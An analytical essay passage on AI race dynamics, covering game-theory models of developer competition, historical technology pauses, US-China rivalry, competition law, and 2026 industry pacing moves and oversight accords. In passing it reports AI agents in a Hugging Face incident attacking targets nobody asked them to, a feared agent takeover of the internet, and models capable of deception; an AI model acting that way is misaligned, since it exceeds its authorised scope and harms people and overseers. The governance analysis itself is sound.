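This could explain why executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. It also means they could sincerely support rules that bind everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a company can sometimes gain by committing to a slower, safer approach if rivals believe the commitment, because they then slow down too. Restricting each company's resources always delays AGI, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

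Gan models a similar race using illustrative numbers, not measurements of real companies. In this scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximize the companies' joint value would lengthen this period to 69 months and lower the probability to about 6%.

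The gap arises because a company that delays by a month bears the full cost of arriving late but, with three companies, counts only a third of the danger it removes. It also gives up some of its chance at the prize. A racing company therefore accepts another month of delay only if this cuts total danger by about 8.3 percentage points on Gan's scale:

3 × 0.25 (impatience, multiplied because each counts a third of the danger) + 7.5 (the prize) ≈ 8.3

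Under a common rule, no developer can gain or lose the prize by moving faster or slower than the others, and a cut of 0.25 is enough.

If one of the three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of their computing that goes to capability research from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, about 27% of the improvement that the common rule would bring. On these numbers, one company's restraint makes a real difference but can't replace a rule. When Gan starts from a 25% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%, competition for the prize explains less than half of the gap, averaged over two ways of calculating its share.

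Gan also considers what would happen if every company immediately published its findings about capabilities. No company could get ahead, so in the model they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Publishing these findings also would not make the AI models themselves easier to interpret.

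All three models assume a trade-off between speed and care. There isn't always one, since customers preferred InstructGPT, the better-aligned model. If a readable design helped developers improve their products, they would have a reason to be careful even in a race. The three models apply best to safeguards that place a heavy burden on developers and mostly protect people other than the customer.

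### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

In TIME in 2023, Grace described the fear that if a careful developer holds back, "someone less responsible" will go ahead. As an argument for racing, it needs four premises:

1. Rivals would continue.
2. They would be less careful.
3. Being ahead brings influence over how AI develops.
4. The careful developer would use this influence well.

Rivals would probably continue, but perhaps more slowly, since their speed depends partly on what they expect others to do. In Gan's scenario, they respond to one company's near-total restraint by cutting research by almost a third. A defender of racing can reply that the rivals would still be ahead, and that any reckless ones would still be reckless after slowing down.

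Every developer can believe its rivals are less careful, but they can't all be right. Racing also makes a careful developer less careful, so what matters is how it will compare with its rivals by the time it wins. Its safety research may also help those rivals. In a simple model by Grace, a rival puts all its effort into speed, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and half of any safety work carries over to the rival. The developer's best choice in this model is to work entirely on safety and give up any chance of winning, even though the rival would handle success slightly worse.

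Grace calls such models flawed, and their results depend heavily on the assumption that half of the research carries over to rivals. She imagines an opponent replying that rivals may ignore the research and may have worse values. This objection is strongest for methods that slow a product down, because a rival will readily copy a filter that needs little computation but has little reason to copy a readable architecture that needs 100 times the computation.

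Some evidence suggests that a leading company can influence its competitors. After Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards against biological weapons, some competitors built similar ones. Anthropic had to be among the leaders to have this influence, but it didn't have to be ahead of all of them. A company could keep such influence despite a delay of a month or two, but this would be harder if it were two years behind. That supports the argument against the forms of transparency that would set a company back the most.

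Good intentions help a developer use its influence well only if it knows what to do. Grace argues that it is futile for the most careful team to win if nobody has learned how to make very powerful AI safe. Competition may also prevent the winner from using its lead to work on safety. Grace's opponent answers that if there is even a small chance of success, the whole future may depend on who succeeds. That could justify racing by a developer with slightly better values, but only if the benefit of those values outweighs any reduction in the chance of success that racing causes.

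The argument requires all four premises. Someone who gives each an independent 70% chance of being true should give all four together about a 24% chance. Even if all four are true, they establish only what a company should do when its rivals won't hold back, not whether it could persuade them to.

Grace returned to this point in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026). She compares developers to cities, each hurrying to pull a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies do, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers. Their hurry does not show that hurrying is in any city's interest. If it isn't, a city may gain more by warning the others than by pulling faster.

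### Technologies that people held back

Grace also uses history to argue that developers have a choice. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Biologists paused some early experiments with recombinant DNA and agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference. Many countries restrict genetic changes to human embryos, though no treaty coordinates these restrictions.

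These cases refute the general claim that nobody can resist a profitable technology. They are weaker evidence about AI, because a country that delays a vaccine doesn't expect a rival to gain a military advantage from it, and few companies had staked hundreds of billions of dollars on cloning. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison because they bring military power. Governments have limited their spread, which Grace counts as an impressive success, but several countries still built them. The closest AI equivalent might be restraint by a few governments and companies, with no guarantee that everyone joins.

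### Rivalry with China

The strongest doubts about collective restraint concern China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country a few months behind on AGI might never catch up, so any agreement would be "extremely unstable". American officials have made similar arguments. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." It also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

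An article from the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe, but each fears the other's success more. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents the same idea in a mathematical model of two states. In the model, the chance that AGI is safe starts near zero and approaches certainty as a state spends longer on safety research, but waiting also gives the rival more time to win.

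Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use these assumptions to argue against racing. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, a race to build it raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of damage to liberal democracy. A government that cares most about survival should want to avoid all three. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a problem of trust, as in the assurance game, rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

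Others question whether China is in this race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that Beijing had not made AGI a national priority. Its policies aimed to spread AI through the economy, and it had begun to build institutions for AI safety. They wrote that the race to AGI was between American companies, which used the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

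Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reported in May 2026 that China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and that the government had made no concerted effort to pool computing power to build either. The article also says Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so it doesn't independently support his view. But Brookings, an American research institute, also describes Chinese developers as competing mainly on goals other than AGI.

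But the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and China promised in its five-year plan of March 2026 to "explore development paths" for it. China's priorities may also reflect its shortage of advanced chips. If so, it could start to race when it has more. The evidence makes it doubtful that China would rush ahead if American companies slowed down, but it can't show what China would do if a long American delay gave it a chance to take the lead.

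The length of the delay therefore matters here too. A safeguard that delays American developers by a month gives a foreign rival little chance to catch up, while a two-year pause could let it catch up or pass them. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that the main contest is between American companies, the US government could also impose the same modest safeguards on most of the leading competitors without a treaty. A long pause would probably need China's cooperation. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" partly because it could come true. In an assurance game, each side will race if it is convinced that the other is racing.

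### Competition law

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, makes it difficult for companies to slow down together. It restricts agreements between rivals because companies that stop competing can raise prices or stop improving their products. If the leading developers agreed to delay better models, customers would wait longer for them, and a regulator might ask whether safety was the real reason. Slowing down could also protect the leaders from new competitors. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention would mainly protect established companies and their profits.

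The law treats some agreements more leniently than others. Gan cites guidance from the US Department of Justice under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Under this guidance, authorities should judge qualifying research ventures and work on standards by a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition instead of condemning them automatically. A shared method for testing whether people can read a model would be easier to defend on this basis than an agreement to limit output or fix prices.

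An agreement on speed falls between these cases, and its legality is uncertain. Even joint safety work can raise antitrust concerns. Under the White House accord of September 2026, six companies promised to meet regularly to set standards. Gan notes that the law firm Crowell & Moring sees a possible problem in these meetings, although the accord does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. Gan thinks the law could distinguish pacing and safety standards from price agreements, but his model leaves out prices and customer demand, so it cannot show that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

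Competition law is therefore a good reason for executives to avoid private deals, but not for doing nothing. A company that decides by itself to release a more transparent model has made no agreement with anyone. Companies can also ask legislators for a common rule. A legislature can require the same safeguards of every developer, and because governments made competition law and can change it, a legislature can also permit specific kinds of cooperation.

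## What developers have done when they held back

A company that says competition leaves it no choice but to race is predicting what would happen if it slowed down. Some developers have slowed down. Their losses and their rivals' responses are better evidence about that prediction than any mathematical model of a race.

### The biologists who stopped in 1974

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter in the journal *Science* about recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance, the ability to make toxins, or DNA from animal viruses. Berg had already shelved a virus experiment of his own.

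The pause lasted about seven months and delayed a few experiments. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued official guidelines in 1976. Berg later wrote that everyone had observed the pause, although many scientists doubted that the danger was real.

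Competitors can therefore stop together without a law, but these scientists had advantages that AI companies lack. The scientists who signed the letter ran some of the laboratories most likely to do the experiments. Anyone who broke the pause would have had to publish the results to get credit, whereas an AI company can train a model in secret and use it to build the next one. There was also little money at stake. Herbert Boyer, who signed the letter, did not co-found Genentech, the first major company to use the technique, until 1976.

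Nobody inspected secret laboratories, either. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a hidden biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. The pause worked among scientists who published their results, but that doesn't show it would have worked on a government that hid its research.

### Anthropic's first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. The company wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had decided to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude commercially in March 2023, by which time the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed.

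Anthropic held back for most of a year, and no rival did the same. It gave up a chance to launch the first widely used chatbot of its kind, though nobody knows how many customers it lost. It may have given up less than it seems, since the company was about a year old and had never run a consumer product.

The race Anthropic hoped to avoid began anyway, so its restraint delayed the race by a few months at most. But holding back didn't ruin the company. In November 2026 it raised $81 billion in the largest stock market listing on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

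### The open letter of March 2023

A week after Claude went on sale, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked every developer to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause and governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

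No leading developer paused in response, and no government required a pause. In July Anthropic released Claude 2, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that developers have to race. Most of the signatories did not run a leading AI company, and they had no way to check whether anyone had stopped. Even developers in an assurance game, where each prefers to stop if the others do, would have needed better evidence that the others would stop. Musk's conduct is consistent with wanting everyone to stop but deciding to compete when they didn't.

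### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model only to selected organizations, which used it to secure their own software in a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Fable 5's safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model.

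Ordinary customers therefore waited about two months, and Anthropic lost two months of general sales. It could probably wait because it was ahead. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. A company seven months ahead can wait two months and still be first. This supports the case for keeping careful developers ahead, at least for safeguards that take weeks rather than years.

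OpenAI also held back that summer. Axios reported that it paused parts of its work on new models after the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Both companies had now delayed something valuable for safety and remained among the leaders.

### Agreement in nine hours

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because developers were using it to build the next generation. The second was that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of such agents could take over the entire internet.

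In 2023, Amodei saw little sense in a pause because he didn't know what developers would do with the extra time. That year's models could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant extent. He compared studying them for such dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, models showed the behaviour researchers needed to study, and Amodei thought that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent them on alignment.

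This argument is reasonable for research on deception but weaker for research on transparency. Anthropic ran its SoLU experiments in 2022, and OpenAI's weight-sparse models are small enough that someone could have trained them in 2023. Researchers working on readable designs would have had plenty to do in another six months.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every leading developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its models and training, similar to that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
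2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Governments help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the problem of checking that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. Bringing in evaluators before slowing down makes sense because developers can't trust one another to slow down unless somebody can check. Amodei also stressed that pacing did not mean halting training.

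The other leading developers agreed with Amodei within hours. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei published at 10 a.m. in Washington, and Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct at 7 p.m. Altman also said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

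Altman accepted that pacing would be expensive. According to Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and that OpenAI did not need to wait for a new law or an exemption from competition law. His statements are hard to reconcile with the claim that competition leaves developers no choice.

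But the executives did not agree on how much to slow down or when to start. They also had political reasons to speak up. Berkowitz points out that members of Congress were demanding action, that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause, and that slowing down voluntarily might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

Rivals did follow Anthropic on evaluators. Altman called them a "great idea" and promised to do the same, and OpenAI had agreements with four outside assessors by mid-November. This took about two months. But giving evaluators desks and laptops takes very little computing power from a company's next model, so the example is weak evidence of whether rivals would copy a measure that takes more.

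### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which was by then part of SpaceX. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

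The companies also promised to keep their AI tools from breaking into other systems in unintended ways, as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports. They did not promise to slow down, and the accord sets no penalty for breaking it. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and repeated his support for building data centres quickly.

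The government got six fierce competitors to sign the same document just 17 days after Amodei's essay, so it is hard to argue that nobody could bring them together. The administration chose to ask for audits rather than a slower pace, even though 55% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken that month said it would be good to slow AI development. In the same poll, 73% worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

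Basu notes that the text leaves room for future "laws or regulations". Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. If they meet these dates, the government will have obtained from all six companies at least a version of what Anthropic had promised alone.

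### Anthropic delays a training run

Two months after the accord, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei (2026) announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and better protect its parameters from theft. No incident had prompted the decision, and Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

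The delay was one of several measures. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists the others:

- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better programs for detecting misuse, which delayed some launches.
- It had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving models to alignment, security and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior people.
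- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to improve later ones.

The 14-day wait addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors. If each new model starts work on its successor immediately, people have little time to find its faults before it influences the next model. Amodei called the wait an experiment and proposed a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days for every leading developer.

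Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that customers can still buy Anthropic's existing models. The company loses sales only later, if the next model arrives late.

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem alarmed. One day's trading proves little, because other news may have moved the price. Still, the rise does not fit the expectation that shareholders will punish any listed company that slows down.

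### How much is six weeks worth?

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The lag formula gives a way to compare it with the cost of a readable model. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company that is six weeks late has given up as much as one that accepts a compute multiple of about 1.3. The last column uses the rough exponent of 0.05:

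| Delay | Compute multiple | Increase in reducible loss it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks (Anthropic's delay) | 1.3 | 1.3% |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 5.9% |
| 12 months | 10 | 12% |
| 24 months | 100 | 26% |

A developer that can wait six weeks could therefore use a readable design with a compute multiple of 1.3. This is slightly more than the multiple of about 1.2 that OpenAI accepted for monitoring its most sensitive work. Six weeks would not be nearly enough for a weight-sparse model. Anthropic is also spending the time on security and alignment, which won't necessarily make the next model easier to read.

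The delay may matter less than the formula suggests. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the figure. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so they can start the training run in January with better methods than they had in November. For the same reason, the company probably falls less than six weeks behind its rivals, and the multiple of 1.3 is best treated as an upper limit.

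The 14-day wait is a less dramatic announcement than the training delay, but Lifland expects it to achieve more. It applies again to every new model, while the training delay happens once. If Anthropic kept up the wait as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from a very uncertain model.

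Some people doubted that Anthropic had given up anything. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim this public. Outsiders would need Anthropic's original training schedule to know whether the pause changed its plans. The embedded evaluators might be able to see that schedule, which is a good argument for having them.

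### What the companies did at the same time

The strongest evidence against the executives' promises is how fast their companies kept moving. In mid-November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The model-testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November. On 29 November, the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model's abilities.

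Anthropic was also speeding up. It had invited the nonprofit evaluator METR to study its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated in early November that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks and then continued at double speed, it would still make about 1.77 times as much progress over a year as it would have at the old speed (2 × 46/52). The delay would cancel less than a quarter of the gain from moving faster. But if effective compute now grows a hundredfold a year instead of tenfold, a six-week delay leaves Anthropic behind by a factor of about 1.7 in effective compute rather than 1.3. So Amodei can be right that six weeks is a bigger sacrifice than it used to be, even though Anthropic is moving faster than it was before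 it promised to slow down.

November's releases do not prove that the promises were empty. The companies had probably begun work on those models before September, and METR's estimate covers months when nobody had promised anything. A better test, which it is too early to apply, will be whether the next generation arrives later than it would have without the promises, and whether Google and OpenAI delay anything comparable.

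The critic Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's strategy makes the race worse. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which rivals copy good safety practices. He says that when recruits join because of a particular practice, as many do, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, then become much more interested in it. He thinks leading the field gives Anthropic more influence, but admits that it also speeds up everyone else. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's idea of the top is "woefully inadequate", so pushing rivals towards it does not justify encouraging them to race to superintelligence.

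Mowshowitz also uses Amodei's admission that a company can influence its rivals without being in the lead, though less than the leader can. If so, Anthropic could slow down further and keep some of its influence, but no company has tried the strategy from a year behind.

### Who should set the pace?

On the night Amodei published his first essay, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that protect them from competitors. It is a fair challenge to companies that say they want to slow down. Anthropic has since partly met it with the training delay and the 14-day wait.

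But a company in a prisoner's dilemma can sincerely want to slow down and still need a law, so its failure to slow down by itself does not show bad faith. Sacks had also spent that day promoting the argument that slowing down lets foreign adversaries catch up. If he believed it, he was daring the companies to do something he considered dangerous.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects to letting the companies decide at all. He accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but argues that Amodei puts his commercial ambitions first, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". OpenAI did delay its listing, but it was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors that month.

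Karpf objects mainly to the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept those supervisors because the law requires it. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn for similar work, they would eventually apply for jobs there. If Anthropic's funders paid them as much as its staff earn, they would depend on the people whose company they were judging. Karpf expects the arrangement to be closer to the one at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after its auditor approved misleading accounts.

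METR published a finding that was awkward for Anthropic, which was promising to slow down. An evaluator under the company's influence might not have done so. But METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic said the details could help others speed up, which may be true, but readers can't verify it.

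Amodei's second essay partly answers Karpf. He asks for mandatory tests by government agencies or organizations they license, and for the government to have the power to block a model's training or release. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. These proposals would take the final decision away from Anthropic, but they aren't binding until Congress passes them.

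Rules can also protect the companies that ask for them. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes the call to slow down as a bid to preserve market dominance. Liu Dian of Fudan University, one of the analysts it quotes, argues that large companies can afford tests and audits that newcomers would struggle to pay for. The newspaper also cites Anthropic's orders for computing power, including more than $100 billion from Amazon over ten years, as evidence that the company had no plan to slow down.

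The newspaper has an obvious interest in discrediting American companies, but Liu's point does not depend on the companies' motives. For example, a hypothetical audit that costs $50 million would take 0.5% of a $10 billion budget but half of a $100 million one. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, similarly objected that a few "commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules under an exemption from competition law. A legislature could reduce the problem by applying the rules only to the most capable models, since Liu's newcomers would be exempt until they built one. That would not satisfy Gomez unless somebody other than the leading companies set the threshold.

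### What if China doesn't slow down?

Days before Amodei's first essay, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause. Axios quotes him saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

Amodei estimates that leading American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay by every American company would therefore use up about 12% to 23% of that lead. Amodei wrote in September that slowing down by more than the lead would create a serious risk to national security.

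This limit is a problem for his plan, because he hoped to gain one or two years for alignment research, which is at least as long as the American lead. American companies can't safely provide all of that time by themselves unless export controls or other measures increase the lead. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and that an agreement with China is therefore probably necessary.

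Huamani and Chan report that Amodei ranks the possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He considers a full slowdown or pause the most difficult. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

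Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that developers can build it safely. They disagree mainly about how much time alignment needs and whether an American pause would persuade China or give it an opportunity.

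China's initial response was discouraging. When a reporter asked about Amodei's essay, its foreign ministry warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Amodei had asked for China's cooperation while supporting limits on its supply of advanced chips, and analysts in Global Times saw this as an attempt to lock in American superiority. Chip controls may give companies more time for safety by lengthening the American lead, but they also make it harder to convince China that a joint slowdown would be in its interest.

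Bessent was predicting what China would do, and neither government had tested the prediction by offering a verified slowdown. Later in September they took a smaller step when the White House arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.
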